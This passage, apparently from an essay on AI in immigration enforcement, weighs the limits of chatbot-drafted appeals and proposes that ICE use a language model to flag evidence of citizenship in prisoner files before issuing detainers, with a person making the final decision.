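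That gain depends on a person reading the appeals, and an office that receives three times as many letters may use software to reject them. People whose chatbot invents a legal rule or a deadline could end up worse off than if they had just sent a copy of a passport. A writing tool also would not help the 200 people in the example who never received a notice.

Agencies could use the same technology to look for reasons to clear people. Before ICE issues a detainer, a language model could search the comments in the prisoner's file, where officers have often left evidence of citizenship, and pass any hint of citizenship to someone with the power to stop the detainer. If the model found nothing, ICE would not count that as evidence that the prisoner is not a citizen, and would still have to interview them.
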